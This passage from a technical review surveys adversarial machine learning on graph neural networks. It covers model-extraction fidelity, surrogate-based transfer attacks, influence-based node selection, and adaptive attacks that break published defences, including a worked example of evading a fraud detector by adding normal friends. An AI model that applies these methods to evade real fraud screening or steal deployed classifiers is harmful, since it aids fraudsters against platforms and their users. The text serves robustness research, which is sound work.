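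On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers, MEA0 with a GCN surrogate and no defence reached 94.9% fidelity to a GCN victim, 92.1% to a GAT and 88.9% to GraphSAGE. The budget was apparently a quarter of the nodes, or about 4,900 queries. A GCN classifies about 78% of PubMed papers correctly, so a surrogate that disagrees with it on only 5% of them must reproduce at least three quarters of its mistakes. The two models therefore agree on more than the correct answers, although separately trained GCNs might share many of those mistakes anyway.

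The same attack did much worse on Computers, a network of products that customers buy together. Fidelity averaged 75.9% for the GCN victim, 73.1% for the GAT and 66.0% for GraphSAGE, with standard deviations of 13.8, 5.5 and 20.2 points over three runs. Part of the reason was that the victims themselves were inaccurate. In another set of runs on this graph, the victim's accuracy averaged 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so the low fidelity doesn't mean that a well-trained model of the same kind would be hard to copy.

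Zhao and colleagues also varied the surrogate's architecture. The table gives MEA0's fidelity in percent. OGBN-Arxiv is a large citation network of papers from 40 subjects. In RomanEmpire, which is built from the text of a Wikipedia article, only 29% of links join nodes with the same label.

| Graph and victim | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, GCN | 75.8 | 60.5 | 45.9 |
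| Computers, GAT | 76.1 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Computers, GraphSAGE | 60.7 | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, GCN | 83.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, GAT | 44.9 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, GraphSAGE | 41.9 | 71.4 | 90.3 |
| RomanEmpire, GCN | 63.1 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| RomanEmpire, GAT | 53.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE | 38.5 | 47.9 | 92.3 |

A surrogate with the victim's architecture isn't always the closest copy. On RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE was the best surrogate for all three victims, and it copied the GCN much better than another GCN did. This is probably because GraphSAGE can learn how much to rely on a node's own features, whereas a GCN has to mix them with the neighbours' features, and neighbours on RomanEmpire mostly belong to other classes. The GCN, the usual surrogate in attacks on graphs, agreed with a GAT victim on fewer than half of the nodes in OGBN-Arxiv. On Cora, the choice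 of surrogate architecture made little difference.

Most of the defences hardly affected fidelity. The next table shows seven defences that limit what the attacker can learn, tested against MEA0 with a budget of a quarter of the nodes. These runs gave higher fidelity on Cora than the runs above. The table also shows the defended victim's accuracy, because a defence that lowers it too much isn't useful.

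| Defence | Cora: fidelity | Cora: accuracy | PubMed: fidelity | PubMed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise on the scores | 92.3 | 79.4 | 94.9 | 77.9 |
| Strong noise on the scores | 89.7 | 79.2 | 92.9 | 75.9 |
| Scores rounded to two bits | 86.8 | 73.3 | 94.3 | 77.6 |
| Label only, no scores | 92.9 | 79.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 |
| Gradient redirection | 92.9 | 79.8 | 94.9 | 78.3 |
| PRADA | 42.4 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
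| Adaptive misinformation | 59.2 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 44.1 |

Withholding the scores didn't help because MEA0 needs only the labels. Adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers to queries that look suspicious, reduced fidelity a lot but also gave wrong answers to many ordinary users. PRADA, a detector Juuti and colleagues designed for image classifiers, looks for unusual distances between queries. On PubMed it cut fidelity by 35 points with no visible drawback, but on Cora it halved the victim's accuracy. The attackers didn't adapt their queries to avoid detection, so even the PubMed result may be optimistic.

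### Does a closer copy make a better attack?

Zhao and colleagues warn that criminals could use a stolen fraud detector to get past screening, but they didn't attack the victims with the copies. No published study seems to have measured both fidelity and attack transfer on the same graph models. The two measurements belong to separate lines of research. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, excludes many papers on black-box attacks because they measure only whether the attack transfers. A simple, direct test would be to make several copies of one victim that differ in fidelity, compute the same attack on each with the same targets and budget, and compare the transfer ratios.

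For images, Jagielski and colleagues extracted copies that matched the victim on every input, apart from rounding errors, and all adversarial examples computed on them transferred. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) argues that a high-fidelity copy should have a decision boundary (the dividing line between inputs that get different labels) similar to the victim's. When the attacker's data resembled the victim's, attacks computed on the paper's copies transferred better than attacks computed on copies made by competing methods.

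When fidelity is less than perfect, a surrogate that agrees with the victim less often can still produce better attacks. Of two copies of a traffic-sign classifier, the one with lower fidelity produced far better attacks. Zhang and colleagues studied two other properties in image surrogates, a smooth loss and a gradient similar to the victim's, and found that both correlated strongly with attack success. Fidelity guarantees neither property, since two models can give the same labels and have quite different gradients.

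*GraphIP-Bench* contains an indirect test on graphs, in its experiments on watermarks. A watermark is a behaviour that the owner plants in a model to recognise stolen copies. In one scheme, the owner trains the model to give a chosen label to any node whose features contain a secret pattern. Zhao and colleagues extracted watermarked victims and checked whether the copies also responded to the pattern. On CoauthorCS, a network of computer scientists who have written papers together, the copy made with MEA0 agreed with the victim on 98.7% of ordinary nodes but gave the planted response only 42% of the time. On Computers, the copy agreed with the victim less often (80%) and gave the planted response more often (60%), though both rates varied widely between runs.

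So a copy can match the victim almost perfectly on ordinary nodes and still react differently to unusual ones. The analogy with attacks is imperfect, because the planted behaviour exists only in the victim and ordinary queries never reveal it. But the weaknesses that attackers exploit may come from the data, so a surrogate trained on similar data could have them without copying them from the victim.

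### What agreement on ordinary nodes misses

Fidelity measures how often two models put a node on the same side of the decision boundary, however far it is from the boundary. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) finds that a surrogate's fidelity rises with its accuracy, and explains that this is because the two models classify many of the same nodes correctly. Many of those nodes are easy to classify, and their labels reveal little about where the boundary lies.

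Suppose the victim and the surrogate are fraud detectors that use only the share of an account's friends who are fraudulent. The victim flags an account if the share is at least 30%, and the surrogate does so if it is at least 50%. In a network with strong homophily, perhaps 95% of accounts have a share below 20% or above 80%. The two models agree on all of these accounts, so fidelity is at least 95%.

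The attacker's account has ten friends, nine of them fraudulent. Adding nine normal friends lowers the fraudulent share to 9/19, or 47%, which is enough for the surrogate to stop flagging the account. The victim would keep flagging it until the attacker had added 21 normal friends. With a budget of nine, the attack succeeds on the surrogate but fails on the victim for every account like this one, despite the surrogate's high fidelity.

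More queries about ordinary accounts wouldn't help, because even a thousand answers about accounts below 20% or above 80% would fit any threshold in between. But if the attacker can set up test accounts with a chosen mix of friends, three queries narrow the range considerably. The victim flags accounts with shares of 50% and 35% but not one with 27.5%, so the threshold must be between 27.5% and 35%. An attacker who plans for 27.5% needs 23 new friends, only two more than the minimum. Real graph classifiers weigh many features and links at once, so finding their boundaries takes far more queries, but the informative queries are still those that test the range earlier answers leave open.

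This is a reason to be careful with rankings by fidelity. One of the twelve attacks in *GraphIP-Bench*, AdvMEA, is based on the 2019 method that queries the victim with altered pieces of its graph. It was among the worst on nearly every graph, with 21.9% fidelity on RomanEmpire compared with 77% for the strongest attacks that query real nodes. An attacker who wants a working copy of the service would rightly reject it. It is possible that its queries, like the ones that worked best on traffic signs, reveal more about the boundary than ordinary nodes do, but nobody has tested whether attacks computed on its copies transfer better. (A surrogate that disagrees with the victim on most ordinary nodes would be an unpromising start.)

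*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* distinguishes a thief, who wants a copy that does the victim's task equally well, from an attacker on "reconnaissance", who wants a copy that matches the victim on all inputs. Matching the victim on all inputs is much harder against a fraud detector than against the paid prediction services considered in extraction studies. A social network doesn't normally tell its users how suspicious they look, so a fraudster may learn the detector's answer only when an account is banned. Each test account near the decision boundary also takes time to build and may be lost.

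An attacker who can query the victim also has less need for a surrogate. The attack in the 2023 node-injection study learns by trial and error from the victim's outputs, without using a surrogate's gradients, and did almost as well as the best attack with full access to the victim.

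## How much of an attack depends on the graph alone

The links alone may determine part of what makes an attack work. That part would be similar for any classifier that spreads information along those links, so even an attacker who can see only the network could find it without copying the victim, and may have less need for a faithful surrogate.

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker who sees neither the victim's weights nor its predictions. The attacker can change the features of only 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora, and can't touch the best-connected ones, just as a fraudster can't easily take over a celebrity's account. The main decision is which nodes to change, and Ma and colleagues choose them using a score computed from the links.

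### From gradients to random walks

The score comes from a GCN that takes a plain average over each node's neighbourhood instead of using the square-root weighting. Each layer computes

$$h_j^{(l)}=\text{ReLU}\Big(W^{(l)}\,\frac{1}{\tilde d_j}\sum_{i} h_i^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over node $j$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde d_j$ is the number of nodes in the sum.

Suppose the attacker changes the features of node $i$. In a network with $L$ layers, the change reaches node $j$ along every route of $L$ steps between them, where a step may also stay in place. At each step, the averaging divides the change by $\tilde d$, the layer multiplies it by its weights, and the ReLU either lets it through or blocks it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, assume that every route is open with the same probability $\rho$. The expected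 gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i}\right]=\rho\,W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\,[M^L]_{ji}$$

$M_{ji}$ is $1/\tilde d_j$ if $i$ is $j$ or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These are the step probabilities of a random walk that is equally likely to stay at $j$ or move to any one of its neighbours, so $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk from $j$ is at $i$ after $L$ steps. The weights and $\rho$ are the same for every pair of nodes, so only the walk determines which nodes influence which, and the attacker can compute its probabilities from the links.

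For example, in the three-node path a–b–c, a walk starting at a is equally likely to stay there or move to b. From b, it has a 1/3 chance each of staying, moving to a, or moving to c. After two steps, it has a 5/12 chance of being at a, a 5/12 chance of being at b, and a 1/6 chance of being at c. A change to c's features therefore affects a two-layer GCN's output for a with a weight of 1/6.

The assumption about the routes is crude, because whether a ReLU blocks a number depends on the features. But when Xu and colleagues mapped the influence of nodes in GCNs trained on Cora, the maps closely resembled those of the random walk. The square-root weighting changes the probabilities only slightly if the two ends of a route have similar degrees. Attention networks resemble a biased walk whose bias is learned, so an attacker can't compute it from the links alone.

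The importance score of node $i$ adds up its influence on all the nodes:

$$I_i=\sum_j\,[M^L]_{ji}$$

This score is the average number of walkers at $i$ after $L$ steps if one walker starts at every node. In the path, it is 1.28 for b and 0.86 for a and c. Ma and colleagues show that the expected rise in the victim's loss is proportional to this score if every node has the same probability of each label and each kind of mistake.

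### More loss without more mistakes

When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer, the loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the feature change, as the theory predicts. But the accuracy soon stopped falling, so a larger change mostly raised the loss without adding many mistakes.

They explain this by diminishing returns. Once the victim mislabels a node, the node's loss can keep rising without lowering accuracy any further. Suppose nodes A and B each strongly influence the same ten nodes, and node C influences six others. A and B have the highest scores, but together they flip only ten labels, whereas A and C would flip sixteen.

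Another reason lies in the derivation's loss, which is the gap between a node's highest class score and the score of its correct class. For a node that the GCN labels correctly, this gap is zero and stays zero after a very small change. The gradient therefore measures only how much the attack worsens the GCN's existing mistakes.

Their correction chooses the nodes one at a time:

1. For each node in the network, list the 30 nodes with the most influence on it.
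2. Choose the permitted node that appears on the most lists.
3. Delete those lists, on the assumption that the victim now mislabels the nodes they belong to. Also rule out the chosen node's direct neighbours, which probably influence many of the same nodes.
4. Go back to step 2 until the budget is used up.

The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy when the attacker can't alter the 10% of nodes with the most links. JK-Net, which Xu and colleagues introduced, combines the outputs of all its layers. Here it has seven layers, and the GCN has two.

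| Network and victim | No attack | Random nodes | Nodes with most links | Random-walk score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Cora, JK-Net | 86.2 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 52.7 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 69.9 | 65.1 |
| Citeseer, JK-Net | 72.9 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 46.6 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 85.7 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| Pubmed, JK-Net | 85.8 | 75.9 | 63.4 | 70.7 | 62.1 |

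The uncorrected score did worse in every row than choosing the permitted nodes with the most links, and on Cora's JK-Net it did worse than choosing random nodes. The corrected score did best in five of the six rows. The attacker also doesn't need to know how many layers the victim has. The attack used four steps for both victims, and Ma and colleagues found that varying the number from three to seven typically changed the accuracy by less than two points.

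The random nodes received the same feature change as the chosen ones, so they show how much damage the change does when the links aren't used to choose nodes. Across all the victims and both degree limits (10% and 30%), random nodes did 34% to 61% as much damage as the nodes with the best corrected scores. By this measure, choosing nodes from the links alone accounted for roughly 40% to 65% of the damage.

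### The part that still came from the model

The feature change, however, depended on the victim. Ma and colleagues altered 2% of the features, using the victim's gradients, averaged over all the nodes, to choose which features to change and in which direction. They describe this as a substitute for knowledge of the subject, since nobody knows what the individual features in these datasets mean. A real attacker would have to obtain that knowledge.

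Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, trained 20 surrogate GCNs on other splits of the data, averaged their gradients and used the resulting feature change against every victim. With the 10% limit on Cora, their best choice of nodes reduced a GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 68.8% and a GAT's from 87.7% to 55.9%. The GAT lost almost twice as much accuracy as the GCN, although all the surrogates were GCNs. Choosing nodes at random did about half as much damage to each victim.

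They also wrote down exactly how the two parts combine. If $S$ is the set of nodes that the attacker changes, the victim mislabels node $j$ when

$$\sum_{i\in S}\,[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j$$

The left side, the influence of the changed nodes on $j$, depends only on the links. The threshold $\theta_j$ depends on the model. It is the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, divided by how much the feature change would reduce that lead if it reached $j$ at full strength. If the lead is 2 and the full change would reduce it by 50, the threshold is 2/50 = 0.04.

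The attacker doesn't know the thresholds and has to guess how they are distributed. One version of the attack treats all values up to 0.01 as equally likely. It then pays to choose the nodes that maximise

$$\sum_j\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\,[M^L]_{ji},\;0.01\Big)$$

This method changes the original random-walk score only by capping the influence counted on any one node at 0.01, so the attacker spreads the changes over the network. The capped version usually reduced accuracy by one to three points more than the earlier correction did. A crude guess about the model was therefore enough to choose the nodes, but the attack still needed surrogates for the features.

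*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a surrogate to choose both the nodes to attack and the changes to their features. For each permitted node, it uses a linear GCN to find the feature changes that would flip the labels of nearby nodes. It then keeps the changes that push towards the same wrong class, because changes that push towards different classes can cancel each other out. The choice of nodes therefore depends on what the attacker can do with their features as well as on the links.

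### A feature change in two factors

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani prove that for a linearized GCN the best feature change is a product of a graph part and a model part. Let $W$ be the product of the layers' weights and $\Delta X$ the table of feature changes. The model's outputs then shift by

$$\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$$

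The attacker may change every node, but the squares of all the changes can add up to at most $\gamma$. The aim is to make the shift as large as possible, measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The best change is

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\mathbf v\,\mathbf w_1^{\top},\qquad v_i=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j\tilde d_j}}$$

The vector $\mathbf v$ sets each node's share of the budget, which depends only on node degrees, counting self-links. The vector $\mathbf w_1$ is the feature direction that $W$ stretches most, and it depends only on the weights.

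A short argument shows why nothing can do better. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

$$\lVert\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\rVert\le\lVert\hat A^L\rVert\,\lVert\Delta X\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert\le 1\cdot\sqrt\gamma\cdot\sigma_1$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the most that $W$ stretches any direction. The degree-scaled matrix $\hat A$ never lengthens a vector, and it leaves $\mathbf v$ exactly as it is. The change $\Delta X^*$ therefore reaches the limit, whatever the number of layers.

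In the three-node path, the degrees with self-links are 2, 3 and 2, which sum to 7, so the shares are $\sqrt{2/7}=0.53$, $\sqrt{3/7}=0.65$ and $0.53$. If there are two features and $\mathbf w_1$ is (0.6, −0.8), the middle node's features change by 0.39 and −0.52 when $\gamma$ is 1. After one layer, an end node gets 0.5 × 0.53 from itself and 0.408 × 0.65 from the middle node, so its share is still 0.53. If an attacker instead puts a share of +0.71 on one end and −0.71 on the other, the two cancel out at the middle node, and each end keeps only half of its share per layer. After two layers, a quarter of the change is left.

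Another version attacks a single target. Each permitted node's share then depends on its influence on the target, and the feature direction depends on the two classes involved. With five feature changes on Cora, this version fooled the GCN in 46 of 200 attempts (23.0%), compared with 39 (19.5%) for Nettack, a difference that could be chance. Its speed advantage is more certain, at 5 milliseconds per target compared with 352 for Nettack.

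### What the surrogate has to get right

If the victim is another linearized GCN on the same graph, the attacker already has $\mathbf v$ and needs the surrogate only for $\mathbf w_1$. Suppose the surrogate's direction $\mathbf w$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the victim's top direction. Then $\mathbf w$ consists of 0.8 times the victim's top direction and 0.6 times some direction $\mathbf r$ at a right angle to it. The victim's weights keep the two parts at right angles, so the size of the output shift, as a share of the largest possible one, is

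$$\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2\,\frac{\lVert W^{\top}\mathbf r\rVert^2}{\sigma_1^2}}\;\ge\;0.8$$

The attack achieves at least 80% of the maximum shift, or 85% if the victim stretches $\mathbf r$ half as much as its top direction. Matching one direction is a much weaker requirement than fidelity, which requires the surrogate to match every label. But it guarantees only the size of the shift, not the number of labels that flip.

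Other architectures don't use $\hat A$. In a GCN that takes plain averages, for instance, equal shares across the nodes pass through the layers unchanged. The degree formula gives the same shares for every victim on a given graph, so its shares are not the best ones for some victims.

Mafi and colleagues computed the two-factor attack on a GCN and applied it to a GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JK-Net. Transfer was nearly perfect on Cora-ML (97.5% to 101.6%) and PubMed (99.5% to 103.8%), the two networks with continuous features. Two gradient attacks transferred about equally well, so near-perfect transfer on these networks is not specific to the two-factor attack. One of the gradient attacks, projected gradient, reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 76 percentage points, compared with 57 for the two-factor attack.

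The next table breaks down the lower transfer ratios on networks with yes-or-no features, in percent.

| Network and attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, two factors | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 |
| Cora, projected gradient | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 |
| CiteSeer, two factors | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 |
| CiteSeer, projected gradient | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 |

Mafi and colleagues summarise the two-factor ratios as 21% to 69%, which doesn't quite match their table. They attribute the lower ratios to differences in the learned weights, and suggest that the gradient attack partly avoids this problem because it recomputes its direction at every step. But it recomputes the direction on the same GCN, so that alone wouldn't bring it closer to the victim. A likelier reason is that the gradient attack can change each node's features differently, while the two-factor attack depends entirely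 on one direction.

### Neither factor works alone

Mafi and colleagues also replaced each factor with random numbers while keeping the total budget fixed. The table gives the GCN's percentage accuracy.

| Network | No attack | Both random | Degree shares, random direction | Random shares, best direction | Both factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| CiteSeer | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
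| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| PubMed | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

The graph's share of the damage is practically zero if the attacker knows nothing about the model. But on Cora-ML, adding the degree shares to the best direction raises the damage from 11 points to 57. This is consistent with the damage being a product of the node choice and the feature change. The percentages from the random-node comparison therefore measure what choosing nodes adds once the attacker has a good feature change, rather than a fixed property of the graph.

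However, the table makes degrees look more important than they are. The random shares are positive for some nodes and negative for others, so the changes to neighbouring nodes tend to cancel, as they did in the path. Mafi and colleagues separately tested an attack that gave every node an equal share with the same sign. With the best direction, its error rate was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with degree shares. On Cora-ML and PubMed, most of the gain in the table must therefore come from pushing all the nodes the same way, which an attacker can do without seeing any links.

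PubMed is an even more extreme case. At the largest budget, adding the same amount to every feature of every node did slightly more damage than the theorem's best change, even though this uniform change uses neither degrees nor weights. This can happen because the theorem maximises the shift in a linear model, not the number of mistakes a real model makes. The result also makes the transfer ratios on PubMed less informative, because such a crude change works so well that an attack doesn't need to match the victim closely.

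All of these attacks with a fixed total budget change the features of the whole network, which a fraudster with a few hundred accounts can't do.

### Why links are different

The theorem covers changes to features, not to links. A feature change passes through a fixed matrix $\hat A^L$, which is why the graph and the weights end up in separate factors. A new link changes the matrix itself, from $\hat A$ to $\hat A'$, and the outputs of the linear model shift by

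$$\big(\hat A'^{\,L}-\hat A^L\big)\,X\,W$$

The existing features $X$ are now in the middle, so the value of a link depends on what the linked nodes contain. In the earlier chain of five papers, B and C had the same number of links, but linking the target to C raised its margin about four times as much as linking it to B, because C was about theory. An attacker who knew only the degrees couldn't have told B and C apart.

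The attacker does not necessarily need a model to tell the classes apart. True labels would also work, as Zügner and Günnemann showed with random changes between and within classes.

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attack through links works when most of the graph is hidden from the attacker. The networks contain several types of nodes, such as papers, authors and subjects. The attacker sees only the targets' direct links, their true labels, and the features of their current neighbours and of some possible new ones. The attacker never queries the victim.

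The attack trains one surrogate on all the visible neighbourhoods. It then searches for swaps that delete one of the target's links and add another of the same type, so the target's degree never changes. As in Wang and Gong's attack, the edits can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The search maximises the surrogate's margin for a wrong class. It also penalises new neighbours that are less similar to the target than the old ones, and neighbourhoods that a separate classifier labels as altered.

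With up to three swaps per target, Blackknife made five kinds of victim model misclassify 54% to 84% of the targets they had originally classified correctly. It had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with three other attacks, two of which use the full graph. The clearest exception was the SeHGNN victim on ACM, a network of research papers, where one of the full-graph attacks succeeded on 95% of the targets and Blackknife on 76%. Against three defences, Blackknife succeeded on 45% to 83% of the targets.

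Gao and colleagues also compared the attack with random swaps on one of the victims, a graph transformer. The next table gives the success rates in percent. The rates for random swaps were calculated from the gains they report. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate classifier that uses only a node's direct neighbourhood.

| Network | Random swaps | Blackknife | Accuracy from the neighbourhood |
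|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (papers) | 31.8 | 84.3 | 91.8 |
| DBLP (authors) | 41.0 | 69.0 | 79.5 |
| IMDB (films) | 38.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |

Random swaps, which need no surrogate or labels, were 38% to 62% as successful as Blackknife. One reason may be that ACM and IMDB have only about three links per node, so three swaps can replace much of a target's neighbourhood. The surrogate added the most on ACM, where a node's neighbourhood predicts its class best, and the least on IMDB, where it predicts the class worst. This order makes sense because a surrogate can learn only from what the attacker sees, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

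The attacker also knows more than the hidden graph suggests. In each network, the targets were 10% of the nodes that the victim classifies, and the surrogate trained on the true label of every target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful to an attacker who can observe only a few targets. A fraudster with many accounts would have many targets, but all would be labeled as fraudulent, and a surrogate also needs examples of normal accounts.

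## Defended victims: what a failed transfer attack does and does not show

Most of the victims so far had no defence. When a victim does have one, an attack computed on an ordinary GCN often fails, and the designers of the defence usually count this as evidence that the defence works. But the attack can fail either because no set of changes within the budget would make the victim misclassify, or because such changes exist and the attack computed on the surrogate didn't find them.

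If $f$ is the defended victim and $\Phi$ is the set of all graphs that the attacker could produce within the budget, the victim's robustness is its accuracy on the worst of these graphs:

$$R=\min_{G'\in\Phi}\text{accuracy}(f,G')\;\le\;\text{accuracy}(f,G'_{\text{found}})$$

An attack finds one graph in the set, so it gives only an upper bound on $R$. If a transferred attack leaves the victim 80% accurate, the worst-case accuracy is at most 80% and could be far lower.

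### A filter that stops one attack and not the next

Wu, Wang and colleagues noticed that Nettack added links between papers with no words in common, so they proposed deleting all such links before running the GCN. This defence is called Jaccard-GCN, after the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words found in either.

In the earlier chain of five papers, T–A–B–C–D, Nettack linked T to D and deleted the link from T to A, which moved T's margin on the surrogate from −0.89 to +0.06. If D shares no words with T, and papers linked from the start share at least one, Jaccard-GCN removes the new link to D but can't restore the deleted link to A. That leaves T with only its own words and a margin of −1.00, so the attack has made the correct label more secure.

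An attacker who knows about the filter can start by adding the theory word to T. If D also contains that word, the two papers now share a word and the filter keeps the link. After all three changes, T's margin is +0.31 and the defended victim mislabels it. With the defence, the attack needs three changes instead of two, but someone who tested only the transferred attack would conclude that T was safe.

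An attack optimised against the actual defended victim, like this one, is called an adaptive attack.

### Seven defences

For *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type and chose seven, mostly the best-known of each type, before running any experiments.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between nodes that have no features in common |
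| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph along with the model's weights |
| GNNGuard | Gives links between dissimilar nodes less weight in every layer, and drops the least similar |
| GRAND | Trains on copies of the data with randomly blanked features, and rewards consistent predictions |
| RobustGCN | Represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain features less weight |
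| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over a node's neighbours with something close to a median |

For several of these defences, the designers looked at the edges that one attack (usually Nettack) had chosen, found a property that set them apart from ordinary edges, and built a filter for it. An attacker can respond by searching only among edges that pass the filter.

### Building an attack around the defence

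Mujkanovic and colleagues followed roughly the same procedure for every defence:

1. Run a search directly on the defended model. For a single target, this can mean trying every possible flip near the target and keeping the best one. For the whole network, it usually means following the gradient.
2. If some part of the defence blocks the gradient or makes it unstable, replace that part with a smoother stand-in during the search.
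3. Use a loss that stops rewarding the attack for nodes the victim already mislabels.
4. Tune the attack's own settings, and if the search stalls, start it from changes that worked on another model.
5. Test the changes on the complete defence, with nothing replaced.

GNNGuard shows why step 2 is necessary. It drops any link between two nodes whose similarity is below 0.1. For pairs below this threshold, strengthening the link slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search never selects them. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation during the search so that these pairs kept a useful gradient.

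SVD-GCN took more thought. It keeps the 50 strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix $A$ and discards the rest, and the gradient of this operation is too unstable to follow. They replaced it with

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the 50 patterns, and $P_{ii}$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of a change at node $i$ survives the projection. $W_{ij}$ is therefore roughly the share of a new link between $i$ and $j$ that gets past the defence.

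The $P_{ii}$ values always add up to the number of patterns. With 50 patterns and the 2,485 nodes of their Cora-ML graph, the average is 0.02, so a new link between two typical nodes keeps about 2% of its strength. Nodes with many links probably have much higher values, because the strongest patterns depend mostly on a few nodes. Nettack tends to choose neighbours with few links, so the defence removes most of its effect. The adaptive attack instead connected nodes with very many links.

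ProGNN was difficult to attack for another reason. Attacks worked only if the victim trained from the same random starting point as the model used in the search. Liu and colleagues had found a similar instability in ordinary GCN surrogates. The remedy for ProGNN was to train several models from different starting points and pick one at random for each step of the search.

A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

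### The gap between transferred and adaptive attacks

For comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary GCN with common settings and applied the same changes to the defended victims. They used Nettack for single targets. For attacks on the whole network, they ran several methods and transferred whichever damaged the GCN most at each budget, so their transferred attacks were probably stronger than most in the literature.

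They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole network, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the links, because once a victim falls below that level, its owner would do better to use that classifier instead.

Replacing the transferred attacks with adaptive ones reduced this area by an average of 40% on Cora-ML and by a similar amount on Citeseer. (This is 40% of the measured robustness, not 40 percentage points of accuracy.) The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Changing 2% of the edges was enough to bring SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%.

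Under the strongest attacks on the whole network, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned just as carefully. Most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. Even this comparison may favour the defences, because many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while each defence faced only new attacks designed by one team.

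The adaptive attacker had two advantages over the attacker with a surrogate, since it knew both the defence and the victim's trained weights. The Nettack results help to separate the effects of the two. Giving Nettack the defended model's weights in place of the surrogate's rarely made it stronger, but restricting its search to edges that the defence would let through made it much stronger. The surrogate's lack of the filter therefore mattered more than its slightly different weights. Wang and Gong's results on LinLBP are similar, in that a wrong edge weight did the attacker little harm but the wrong type of model could do a lot.

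This suggests that an attacker without access to the victim could still do well by guessing the kind of defence and building it into the surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues came close to testing this. They took the strongest attack on each of their eight models (the seven defences and the GCN) and applied it to the other seven. The attack designed for the victim did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases, but for many victims another defended model was also a good surrogate. Changes computed on ProGNN transferred particularly well, and for poisoning, combining ProGNN with RobustGCN worked better still. Fenaux and colleagues also found that attacks computed on defended surrogates transferred better to defended image classifiers.

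Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs isn't robust. Passing the test is less conclusive, because SVD-GCN would have passed part of it if the collection had contained no attacks designed for that defence.

### A benchmark with tuned victims

In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues gave each attack one fixed surrogate and mostly studied attackers who don't know what defence the victim has. They tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on six graphs. They reported results for nine defences, although the abstract mentions eight. They tuned every victim and surrogate on clean data, as a company would before deploying a model, which took about 354,000 of the benchmark's 453,000 training runs.

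The baseline, L1D-RND, uses no surrogate and no labels. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or delete a link. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the sampled node with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values.

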